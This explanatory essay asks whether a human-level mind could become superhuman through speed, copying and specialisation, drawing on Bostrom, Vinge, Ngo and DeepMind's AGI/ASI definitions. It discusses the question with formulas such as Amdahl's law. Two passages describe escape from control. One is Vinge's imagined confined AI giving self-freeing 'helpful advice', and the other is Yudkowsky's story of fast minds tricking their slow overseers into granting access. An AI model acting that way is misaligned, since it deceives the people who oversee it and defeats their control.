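# Could a human-level mind become superhuman through speed, copying and specialisation?

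## What it would mean for a human-level mind to be superhuman

A superintelligence usually means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A machine might surpass people by having better thoughts than any person, but it might also do so with thoughts of ordinary quality. A *human-level mind* is a system about as capable as one person across most intellectual tasks, working at a person's normal speed. It could become *superhuman in practice* if someone ran it much faster, ran many copies of it, or trained many versions for different jobs and organised them well. Superhuman in practice means achieving what no person or human organisation could achieve in the time available, whatever the quality of each thought.

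Suppose a chemist wants to know why a promising catalyst stops working after a few hours of use, and the problem would normally take her a year. If she could think 100 times faster, this 100x *speed-up* would let her do the same year's worth of thinking in under four days. If she still took the whole year, she would have a century of *subjective time* (thinking time measured at normal human speed), and could carry a single line of thought through all of it. Her chemical reactions would run no faster, though, so a two-week test would feel to her like nearly four years.

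If there were instead 100 of her, each thinking at her ordinary speed, they would still do 100 years of thinking in one year, but none of them would have thought about the catalyst for longer than a year. They could pursue a hundred hypotheses at once, but they couldn't speed up a derivation in which each line depends on the one before, because only one of them could work on it at a time. Since they all learned the same chemistry from the same teachers, an idea that would never occur to her would probably not occur to any of them.

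A hundred trained specialists would also put in 100 person-years in a year. If each had trained for ten years, they would bring a combined thousand years of learning, much of it in subjects the chemist barely knows, such as surface physics or instrument design. That is the attraction of *specialisation*, dividing work so that each mind learns and does only part of it. But the physicist has to explain things to the chemist, and somebody has to decide who does what and fit the results together. This extra work is called *coordination cost*, and the chemist working alone at high speed avoids it.

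How much more work speed or copying produces is a separate question from whether it produces anything that was out of reach before. If the hundred copies each solve a separate problem of the usual size, they multiply the chemist's output by 100 but solve no problem that she couldn't have solved alone. If the catalyst problem needs eighty years of continuous thought by one person, no ordinary chemist will ever solve it, but the fast one might.

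### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by something like several factors of ten. His simplest example is a fast whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to think as that person does. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform every existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, by a margin comparable to the one between people and chimpanzees or dolphins.

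Speed-ups belong to the first of these, copies and specialists to the second. A hundred chemists fall far short of the second, since by Bostrom's standard even a 50% rise in the world's population would not come close. As an example that would qualify, he imagined a planet with today's communications and a million times today's population. If a scientist of Newton's rank appears once in every 10 billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once, though nobody on that planet would think better than people on Earth do. (Whether great discoveries rise in step with population is a contested historical question.) Bostrom added that as the members of a collective become more closely integrated, they may become a single mind, and the collective may then become a quality superintelligence. A *group mind* is a set of minds that exchange information and act together closely enough to be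 judged as one problem-solver.

Bostrom then distinguished what each form could do with its own abilities, its direct reach, from what it could do after building something better, its indirect reach. Any of the three could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two, so their indirect reach is the same. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because by the same reasoning Bostrom gave present-day humanity the same indirect reach, assuming that people will eventually build some kind of superintelligence. He did think that any of the three would get there sooner than we will. But equal indirect reach doesn't imply equal speed, and to be superhuman in practice a mind must achieve its results within a limited time.

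The AI researcher Yorick Wilks, in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), found even the weak claim odd. He argued that speed and quality are independent, and saw no reason why a faster intelligence should make a leap in quality. Processors had become enormously faster, but that alone hadn't made AI any better; the improvements came from better theories and algorithms and from greater capacity. This is fair as history, but it doesn't really answer Bostrom's point. Bostrom supposed that fast minds could do the research that produces better theories and algorithms, not that speed turns into quality by itself. Wilks is right, though, to leave open whether human-level researchers can find the way to a better kind of mind at all, however long they think.

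The forms of superintelligence differ in their direct reach. Bostrom suggested, with heavy hedging, that speed is best for a long series of steps that must come one after another, while a collective is best for tasks that divide into separate pieces or need many different skills and perspectives. He suspected that some problems are beyond any loosely organised collective of ordinary people, however large, because their parts all depend on one another and no intermediate steps can be checked separately. He gave an example from the arts: Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* by himself, and it's hard to believe that an office building full of hacks could have produced its equal. A quality superintelligence might solve problems of this kind, and so, "perhaps", might a speed superintelligence.

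*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, goes further and argues that a fast mind can do anything at least as well as a comparable collective. The collective has to split the task, usually loses more to communication, and can't finish any single piece as quickly. Someone who runs at 10x speed will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people who all search for it will find it only a little sooner than one person would. The obvious objection is that people in a group know different things and approach problems differently. The notes reply that one fast mind could try the different approaches in turn.

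That reply seems right for pure thought, provided that the fast mind can learn to think in the other ways and doesn't just repeat its own. It is less convincing for tasks that involve the physical world, where a hundred chemists have a hundred pairs of hands. Working in greater numbers can also make new things possible, as well as getting more done. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of animals that hunt together to catch prey that none of them could catch alone.

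### Serial work, parallel work and Amdahl's law

*Serial work* consists of steps that must wait for earlier steps, so that extra workers cannot shorten them. *Parallel work* consists of steps that different workers can do at the same time. Nearly every real project mixes the two, and computer engineers have a standard formula for what happens when only part of a job gets faster. They call it Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

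$$\text{total speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *p* and the faster part now takes *p*/*s*. The total speed-up is the old time divided by the new time.

If the chemist spends nine tenths of her year thinking and one tenth waiting for reactions to finish, then *p* = 0.9. A 1,000x speed-up cuts her thinking time from 328 days to about eight hours but leaves the 36 or so days of waiting unchanged. Her year's work then takes about 37 days, which makes her 9.9 times faster overall. No value of *s* can make her more than 10 times faster, because the waiting alone takes a tenth of the year. A 100x speed-up would already make her 9.2 times faster, and increasing it to 1,000x would save her only three more days.

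| Share accelerated (*p*) | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | *s* = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The same formula applies to copies if *s* is the number of workers and *p* is the share of the work they can divide among themselves. For a sped-up mind, *p* is instead the share of the time spent thinking, whether or not the thoughts depend on each other. These shares can differ greatly for the same job. A long proof in pure mathematics is almost all thinking, so *p* is close to 1 for a fast mathematician, but a hundred mathematicians may find little of it they can divide. Testing ten thousand compounds for some property is easy to divide, so a large group with enough laboratories finishes quickly, while a single fast thinker spends most of the time waiting for results. The formula overestimates the speedup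 for groups because it has no term for the time spent coordinating.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, a limitation that matters more for the second question, the one about reach. Someone who could think a thousand times faster but run experiments no faster would calculate more and test less. If the chemist at 100x keeps her full year instead of finishing early, she can put 90 subjective years of thought around the same five weeks of reactions. The formula limits how much sooner she can finish the original project, but not what she might notice in her data after the first few decades of thought.

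### Superhuman compared with whom?

If superhuman means more capable than a typical individual, many existing things qualify. Large companies routinely design and build airliners, which no one person could do. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* therefore accepts that corporations are superintelligent in a limited sense. It places them closest to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, though well below what he meant by the term.

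A human-level mind would find it harder to outperform the best expert. If the expert is ahead because of what she knows, a sped-up mind can use its subjective time to catch up, but more time may not help if her lead comes from ideas that the other mind would never have.

Large organisations are harder still to surpass, because they already use many people and specialisation. A company that employs 50,000 people won't fall behind just because a rival has a hundred copies of someone. Speed is different because, as Bostrom remarked, we have ample experience of human-level minds working in groups but none of human-level minds that differ much in clock speed.

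The human side of the comparison also changes. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and people have acquired writing and printing. Bostrom suggested that, because of these changes, present-day humanity is already approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty when defining their terms in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. If people may use any technology they can invent, they can match a superintelligence at any task by first building one.

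They solved this by fixing the date of the technology that the human experts can use. They define *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, as a system about as intelligent as a single human, performing at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. *ASI*, artificial superintelligence, must exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. It must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It should also need less time than the experts, perhaps a tenth or less. They allow an ASI to consist of millions of *instances*, or running copies of an AI model.

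Some arithmetic shows how high this bar is. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 person-years. To match those hours within a single year, a human-level mind would need a 200,000x speed-up, or 200,000 instances with no time lost to coordination. This also counts a median person's hour as equal to an expert's, which it plainly isn't for most research. But no human is an expert in everything, so a system could fall well short of this bar and still have a broader range of expertise than any person. Genewein and colleagues grant that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks, and above it in none, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

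The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), preferred a sliding scale. His *t-AGI* is a system that outdoes most human experts at most kinds of intellectual work when each expert gets time *t* per task. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI has to sit exams and do most of the single tasks that make up white-collar work, and a one-month AGI has to make scientific discoveries and carry out plans on the scale of founding a company. Ngo thought that a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can almost always split longer projects into parts that don't require anyone to hold the whole in mind. That is a substantial assumption, and Bostrom doubted it for his hardest problems.

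To cover groups, Ngo added a second number. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of *n* people who work together on a task for time *t*. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could beat all of humanity working together for a year. DeepMind's minimum is roughly (10 years, tens of thousands) in this notation, leaving aside its restriction to 2010 technology and its demand for extra speed. Group size matters less when *t* is short, because even eight billion people can organise almost nothing in one minute and would do little better than their quickest member.

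Ngo's scale sets a time limit for the humans but not for the machine. A system that took five years to beat a one-year human effort would still qualify, but it wouldn't be superhuman in practice, where the machine's time also matters.

In the discussion under Ngo's post, one commenter objected that clock time is a poor measure of what goes into human work. A leading string theorist can answer a hard question in a second because he has spent years on the subject. The commenter had spent a month or two designing an unusual laser sensor, and the new concepts he developed made later questions about it easy. He thought that if a language model of that time couldn't answer such a question in five minutes, it probably couldn't in a thousand years. Ngo replied that a month of research on a sensor is a one-month task, which his scale already covers. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, but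 the disagreement matters for how useful a speed-up would be. A mind that doesn't keep learning while it works gains less from extra time because it will soon run out of things to do with it.

A human-level mind, as defined here, learns as people do, so it gains as much from a subjective year as a person would. Real AI systems are more uneven, far above people in some tasks and below them in others. Language models, for example, can take in several books in seconds. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first system to reach the human median in every area will already be superhuman in many, because current models are ahead of people in many respects and lack only generality. Laboratories are therefore unlikely to build the fast chemist or her hundred copies. The human-level mind is an idealisation that holds the quality of thought at one person's level, so that any gain has to come from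 speed, numbers or organisation. When a real system beats a team of people, it is often hard to tell whether it won through speed and numbers or because it was already better than they were at some crucial step.

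## Arguments about a mind that thinks faster

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used a thought experiment about speed to argue that nobody could keep a superhuman AI locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge thought that over a few subjective years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free, and the masters would have only a couple of minutes to see through it.

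Vinge called this *weak superhumanity*, meaning that the thoughts are of human quality and only their speed is unusual. He added that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks at that rate would still allow about 57,000 years of thinking. *Strong superhumanity* would involve more than faster thinking. Vinge found it hard to say exactly what else, but he thought the strong kind was the better guide to the future, and he noted that most speculation about superintelligence was really about the weak kind.

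Bostrom's own examples are whole brain emulations, in a passage of *Superintelligence* that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At 10,000x, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At 1,000,000x, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The thesis claim is plausible, because a four-hour afternoon at 10,000x is about four and a half years of work without sleep, which should be enough in any subject that doesn't need a laboratory. The outside world would look almost frozen. Bostrom imagined the emulation watching a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for several hours, though at 10,000x a one-metre fall would seem to last about an hour and a quarter. *Superintelligence 5* summarises him as saying that the emulation might partly avoid the slowness of the outside world by having a tiny body or living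 in a virtual world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made humanity the fast mind in his story *That Alien Message* (2008). Stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second, and after six weeks the bits make up a single picture. The next picture comes ten years later. The senders turn out to be slow, rather stupid beings who are running our universe on a computer. People study them, talk them into granting internet access, and trick one into mixing some vials that produce tiny machines in the aliens' world. All this takes half a billion years in humanity's time and three days in the aliens' time.

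That is a speed-up of about 60 billion, 60,000 times Bostrom's larger figure. Yudkowsky also gives his humans advantages other than speed: an average IQ of 140, a potential Einstein in every thousand people, and a whole civilisation that renews itself every generation. One person of ordinary ability who had to spend half a billion years on the same problem would be in a very different position.

### From fast components to fast thoughts

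The large speed-up factors come from comparing hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes Bostrom as writing that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. That is a ratio of ten million. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 120 metres per second, and signals inside a computer travel roughly two million times faster.

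Neither ratio measures how much faster a machine would think. The brain makes up for its slow parts by using about 86 billion neurons at once. A single processor that updated them one at a time, at two billion a second, would need 43 seconds to update them all once, and a neuron can fire thousands of times in that period. That machine would think far more slowly than a person despite its faster parts. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compared how quickly brains and computers move information internally, and estimated that the brain was still somewhat ahead of the supercomputers of the time.

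*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes the argument more carefully. It takes transistors that switch a billion times a second and neurons that fire at most a hundred times. It then allows a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of each firing:

$$\frac{10^9}{10^3 \times 10^2} = 10^4$$

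On these assumptions a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The allowance of a thousand serial steps covers only the information that a firing carries, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. According to the supplement, scientists have no agreed figure for that computation, but it would be surprising if it took much more than a thousand steps in series. The supplement gives 10,000x as an illustration of what physics permits, not as a forecast.

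Whether anyone could afford to run such a machine is far less certain. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites an estimate that a brain emulation would need between 10^18 and 10^25 operations per second just to keep pace with a living brain. On a computer that performs 10^22, the emulation would run at 10,000x if the low figure is right and at a thousandth of normal speed if the high one is. Even this assumes that engineers can turn extra computing power into speed. Computers have lately gained power mostly by doing more things at once, Sotala points out, and a mind on such hardware might end up with something like a larger working memory instead of a faster clock. (That would be a change in the quality of its thinking, and it might well be worth more.)

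### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

Fast minds could also go to work on making themselves faster. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out this argument, which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and to an early essay by Yudkowsky. Suppose that human-level AIs need two subjective years to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

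$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

Speed would grow beyond any limit within four years. Chalmers calls this a *speed explosion* and distinguishes it from an *intelligence explosion*, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. In principle, either could happen without the other. He assumes that a mind doesn't become more intelligent just by running faster, so a human-level mind could run a million times faster and still fall short of what he calls AI+, an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. This is partly a matter of definition, and the fast mind could still be superhuman in practice. But anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion from faster hardware alone must still answer Wilks's objection that speed and quality are independent.

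Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would eventually stop a speed explosion. Sotala mentions a more ordinary obstacle, the time needed to build the new computers. If manufacturing takes three months of the first two-year cycle and never gets faster, ten doublings take six years instead of four. Speed can then never double more than four times a year, however fast the designers think, so growth would still be extremely fast but speed would not become infinite.

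### Vinge's dog and Deutsch's universal explainers

Vinge also raised the best-known objection to the idea that speed alone could make a mind superhuman. He asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast, would reach any human insight after "a thousand years of doggy living", which it presumably would not.

What the example rules out is easier to see with a simple model. If a mind has a constant chance λ per subjective year of hitting on some idea, its probability of having found the idea after *t* subjective years is

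$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

A dog trying to learn calculus has a λ of zero, so thinking faster would not help it. For a person working on a very hard idea, λ may be small but above zero. If it is one in a thousand per year of thinking, a forty-year career gives a 4% chance of success, while one calendar year at 1,000 times human speed gives 63%. Speed can therefore make an unlikely achievement likely, provided λ is above zero. The disagreement is about whether λ is zero for humans on any important ideas.

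In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate the computations of any other. He concludes that a human brain can think anything an artificial mind can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, he holds that people can explain anything that has an explanation. He says that supposing some truths are qualitatively beyond us amounts to appealing to the supernatural.

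The dog example is consistent with Deutsch's view. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that animals follow very sophisticated inherited programs but don't create explanations. A wolf can chase a rabbit through a forest it has never seen, but it can't tell a story about the chase. A faster dog would only run its inherited program more often. Deutsch also guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, and Vinge made the same exception for a cleverly rewired dog.

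Vinge and Deutsch could therefore agree about dogs and still disagree about people. Vinge has to assume that there is at least one more step above us, to a possible mind that compares to us roughly as we compare to dogs. Deutsch has to assume that there is only one such step and that we have already taken it, which he says he assumes tentatively. Nobody has an example of a mind above the human level, so the disagreement is hard to settle by evidence.

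The proof about universal computers doesn't settle it either. A person with enough paper and patience could carry out by hand every step of a program much cleverer than she is and still understand none of it. A commenter under the forum post made this objection, saying that to understand a result he has to fit it into a picture of the world as well as compute it. Another argued that a finite memory limits which theories a person can entertain at all, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in kind. Someone replied that people can create more memory whenever they need it. A notebook does add memory, but it only stores the parts of an argument, and its owner still has to see how they fit together.

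Even if Deutsch is right, being superhuman in practice depends on what a mind can do in limited time, and he grants that some route-planning problems would take longer to solve than the universe will last. He also thinks it's a fallacy to worry about AIs on ever better hardware, because people will use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand human brains so easily. If machines get the speed-up thirty years before people do, then on Deutsch's theory, for those thirty years people would have the same intellectual range as the machines but much less time to think.

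### One mind in every role

On either view, a human mind that ran fast enough could learn a great many jobs. If a company's 1,000 employees practised fifty different professions, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could spend ten subjective years on each profession and finish in 18 days. It wouldn't need meetings to coordinate the work, and if the work was all thinking, it could then do a year's worth of it in about five weeks.

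This is an extreme case of the claim in *Superintelligence 5*, by the AI researcher Katja Grace, that a fast mind can usually match a comparable group. Grace also noticed that organisations are slow compared with their own members. If someone steals chewing gum from Target, the American retailer, an employee can react as quickly as any individual, but the company as a whole can't work out a response in time. Its managers had to do that months earlier, when they wrote the procedures. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom similarly argues that the scientific community is not an intellect because nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. A fast mind that had learned every role could hold that conversation, and could use the whole firm's knowledge to respond to the theft while it was happening.

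Learning fifty professions takes more than reading, however. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* explains that practice improves a skill only when the learner finds out how well she did. It reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of occupations in which experts perform well, such as chess, mathematics and weather forecasting, and those in which they perform badly, such as clinical psychology, stockbroking and the work of court judges. A fast mind could check its own proofs as quickly as it wrote them, but it would have to learn forecasting from old records or wait for tomorrow's weather. As a psychologist it might gather centuries of subjective experience and be little better than a beginner, because it could learn so little from its patients' lives about which of its judgements had been right.

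Forgetting is a more basic problem. Someone who learned surgery and then spent 200 subjective years on other trades would probably have to relearn most of it. Good notes would certainly help, and Deutsch likes Einstein's remark that he was cleverer with his pencil than without it, but notes preserve facts much better than skills. In a real company, different people do the surgery and the accounts, so each stays in practice.

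Vinge also expected burnout. Sotala describes a remedy that Carl Shulman proposed for emulations, which is to save a copy of the mind while it is rested and motivated, and go back to that copy whenever the running one gets tired. This would work for routine jobs but not for a century-long train of thought, because the restored mind would remember nothing after the save. Shulman also suggested editing out the neural effects of boredom and fatigue, which avoids this loss but requires a much better understanding of the brain.

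Fixed habits may be the most serious limit, and Deutsch gives the best reason to worry about them. He believes that prehistoric people had the same mental potential as us, but hardly anyone invented anything for hundreds of thousands of years because, he argues, their cultures trained children never to depart from tradition. If he is right, an enormous amount of human thinking time produced almost nothing new. A modern scientist would start with better habits, but she would then spend centuries alone with the same assumptions. The formula above is therefore optimistic in treating λ as constant, since failing to find the idea in her first hundred years is some evidence that she never will.

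She would also lack a second opinion. In Yudkowsky's story, researchers periodically show the first 32 rows of a picture to brilliant students who have never seen the alien data, then test how well the students' theories predict the other 224. A single mind can't test itself this way because it has already seen all the rows. It could run an earlier saved copy of itself that hadn't seen them, but then there would be two minds.

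A single fast mind could still plausibly replace an organisation that mostly calculates, writes or designs things, where it can check the results as it goes. It would be a worse substitute for an organisation that relies on its members disagreeing with each other.

### Thought that has to wait for the world

On his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He says that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age, and that no AI could produce working fusion in a day by thinking about the record of past nuclear experiments. Without prototypes, experiments and failures, he writes, a mind has "thoughts but not results". *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group as Grace's notes, summarises his view as being that faster thought can't speed up progress very much. His own words are milder, since he hopes that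 AI will speed up discovery significantly and rejects the idea that the results would come at once.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, used the economic idea of marginal returns to ask how much extra intelligence helps when other things, such as slow experiments on cells or scarce data, limit progress. He guessed that AI might fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten, a roughly tenfold speed-up. He was thinking of millions of AI instances more capable than leading scientists, not of one human-level mind.

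By Amdahl's law, the gain from faster thinking depends on how much of a project's time is spent waiting. Suppose that a study of ageing in mice takes ten years: four years of thinking and writing, and six years of experiments, in three two-year rounds. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster would finish the study only 1.7 times faster, because the experiments would still take six years. The same mind would finish a ten-year project in pure mathematics in 37 days if 1% of the ten years was spent waiting for computer calculations.

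But the mouse calculation assumes that the fast mind would run the same three rounds. It could instead spend three days, or 82 subjective years, on the existing literature before starting any experiments. If that allowed it to design one round that answered the questions from all three, the project would take two years and the speed-up would rise to five. Vinge's precedent for replacing trials with thought was that people can run through possibilities in their heads, and they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which works only through trials on living animals.

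Information theory limits how much a mind can learn from each experiment, and Yudkowsky thought that people come nowhere near that limit. One bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, so it takes at least log₂ *N* yes-or-no experiments to pick out one of *N* equally likely hypotheses. For a million hypotheses that is 20 experiments, whereas a researcher who tested them one at a time would need half a million on average. Real experiments are noisy and seldom divide the possibilities so evenly, but the gap leaves plenty of room for better design. Yudkowsky claimed that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

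His story also illustrates the limits of thinking without new data. After ten years of work on the first picture, his physicists still have two leading theories. In one, the picture shows objects in a space of five dimensions, and in the other it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The stars then take about two minutes to send the first 128 bits of the second picture, which favour the five-dimensional theory. The physicists' long preparation let them use those two minutes well.

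In some systems, even excellent preparation helps little. Small errors in a weather model grow as the forecast reaches further ahead, and Sotala notes that many kinds of prediction need exponentially more measurements to look further ahead. A mind running at a million times normal speed would still need those measurements. Sotala adds that we can't tell from the existence of such limits whether people are already close to them, and outside a few well-studied fields like weather forecasting, nobody really knows.

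## Arguments about copies, specialists and group minds

Groups of people with ordinary minds often do things that no member could do alone. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects possible reasons for this, most of which fall under four mechanisms: members can do more at once, pool their judgements, catch one another's errors, and specialise. Digital copies could use all four, but they start out with the same knowledge and blind spots, which matters a great deal for some mechanisms and hardly at all for others.

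### Doing more at once

Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, and it makes little difference whether they all think alike. Copies of one mind would therefore gain about as much from working in parallel as a group of different people would.

A group can also extend its reach if many members attempt the same hard problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and the attempts are independent, each fails with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

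$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With *q* = 0.05, one attempt will probably fail, but fifty attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. A fast thinker gains from extra years in much the same way.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. A 5% success rate might mean that every copy has a one-in-twenty chance on each problem, or that every copy can solve the same one problem in twenty and none can solve the rest. In the second case, fifty copies are no better than one. Copies of a single mind probably fall between these two cases.

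Somebody also has to recognise the right answer. Suppose a test passes every correct answer but also a tenth of the wrong ones. Fifty attempts at *q* = 0.05 yield on average 2.5 correct answers and 4.75 wrong ones that pass, so only about a third of the passing answers are correct. Mathematicians can check a formal proof almost perfectly, but nobody can check a business strategy that way. A chemist with fifty explanations of why a catalyst is losing activity still has to run experiments to find the right one.

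### Pooling judgements

An average of many guesses is usually closer to the truth than a single guess, because some people guess too high and others too low. How much closer depends on how similar their errors are. If each of *n* estimates has variance *s*², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, the variance of the average is

$$s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

This is because each person's error is the sum of a part that everyone shares, with variance *rs*², and a private part, with variance (1 − *r*)*s*². Averaging divides the variance of the private part by *n* and leaves the shared part unchanged. The typical error is the square root of the variance. The table gives the typical error of the average as a percentage of that of one estimate.

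| Correlation (*r*) | 10 estimates | 100 estimates | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 46% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 78% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

At *r* = 0.6, averaging the answers of even an unlimited number of copies leaves about 77% of one copy's typical error, and the first ten copies provide nearly all of the gain. The average of a million such copies is less accurate than that of two independent judges of the same ability. Identical copies that see the same evidence and have no randomness in their thinking would all give the same answer, so averaging would not reduce the error at all.

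Owners could reduce *r* by giving the copies different evidence, training or instructions. Machine-learning engineers already do something similar when they combine several models built in different ways. AI Impacts notes that such a combination won the Netflix prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films. Finding out how far *r* would fall among copies of one mind would require experiments.

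### Catching one another's errors

A group that talks can throw out bad guesses that an average would include. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment by Shaw in which most of the suggestions that groups rejected on the two hardest problems were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them.

Suppose a long proof contains 100 errors and each reader notices 70 of them. If the readers miss errors independently, three readers together will miss about three errors. If the readers are copies of one mind, and 20 of the errors are of a kind that mind never notices, those 20 will remain however many copies read the proof.

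Copies would still be useful reviewers. Many errors are slips, and an instance that didn't make the slip has a good chance of noticing it. A fresh copy also has no stake in the argument and hasn't spent months getting used to it.

### Specialisation

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin factory that split the work into about eighteen operations, such as drawing out the wire, straightening it and cutting it. Ten men who divided these operations among themselves made some 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith doubted that an untrained man working alone could make twenty. He gave three reasons for the difference: each worker becomes more skilful at his one task, he loses no time switching between tasks, and he is more likely to invent a machine that does the task.

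Specialisation can make new things possible as well as increasing output. A hospital treats many illnesses that no single doctor could treat, and Genewein and colleagues remark that, even with all the right books, Einstein couldn't have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food.

Smith thought that the size of the market limits how finely people divide their work, since a village can't keep a full-time pin-straightener busy. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that the cost of coordinating the specialists is more often the limit, and that a larger stock of knowledge makes finer division worthwhile. In a simplified version of their model, a team of *n* specialists produces, per member,

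$$K\sqrt{n}-\lambda n$$

*K* is larger when there is more knowledge to use, and *λ* measures coordination cost. (It has nothing to do with the *λ* used earlier for the chance of finding an idea.) The first term grows more slowly as the team expands, while the second grows steadily, so at some size another specialist costs more than she adds. The best size is

$$n^*=\left(\frac{K}{2\lambda}\right)^2$$

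With *K* = 10 and *λ* = 0.5, the best team has 100 members, and each produces 50 units, compared with 9.5 for a lone worker. Halving *λ*, which sets how much output is lost to coordination, raises the best size to 400 and doubles what each member produces. The numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the gains from specialisation can depend on how much effort coordination takes.

### Training one specialist and copying it

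Human specialists are expensive because each has to learn the subject from the beginning. Sotala notes that a child needs two or three decades before doing productive work, while copying a digital mind costs nothing beyond the hardware to run it. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a world of brain emulations, or "ems", in which an employer trains one em for a job and then copies it a million times. He gave Gizmodo the example of training one good lawyer and then making a billion copies.

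If a thousand hospitals each need specialists in fifty fields, and each field takes ten years to learn, human trainees need 500,000 years of study in total. Fifty digital trainees would need 500, and every hospital could then run copies of all fifty. Copying also weakens Smith's limit. A skill that takes ten years to learn and helps with one case in a million is a poor career for a person, but the owners of a digital specialist could start a copy whenever a case came up and stop it afterwards.

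Copies would still have to coordinate, but Sotala gives several reasons why they might find it easier than humans do. People misunderstand each other partly because they attach different ideas to the same word, and copies of one mind would share most of their ideas. Digital minds could also send each other far more information at once, and if their skills come in separable modules, one mind could learn a skill and pass it to the rest. Finally, minds with no self-interest would have no reason to free-ride. In a large human group, each member's contribution affects the result so little that a selfish member does better to let the others do the work.

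If a digital physicist and a digital chemist began as copies of one student, they think alike, so they understand each other easily, but their errors are also highly correlated. An organisation of copies would probably be very good at carrying out a plan but less good at noticing that the plan was wrong.

It also isn't clear how much today's AI systems would gain from specialising. People specialise because nobody can learn everything, but a large language model has already been trained on text about most subjects. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial, with the same general model given different instructions. They attribute the efficiency gains of such groups mostly to parallel work, and consider it unclear whether that will remain true.

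### Superorganisms and clans

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered what emulations could do if they were willing to sacrifice themselves for their copies. He called such a group a *superorganism*. Its members would let others delete them because they would care about the group's shared aims rather than their own survival.

This willingness would let a superorganism avoid burnout by starting a rested copy for every short job and deleting it as soon as it finished. A self-interested emulation would refuse such a short life. Shulman thought that using rested copies this way might multiply output severalfold on tasks of less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the superorganism would have one copy learn the necessary background, save that copy's state, and then start workers from it to do the separate parts.

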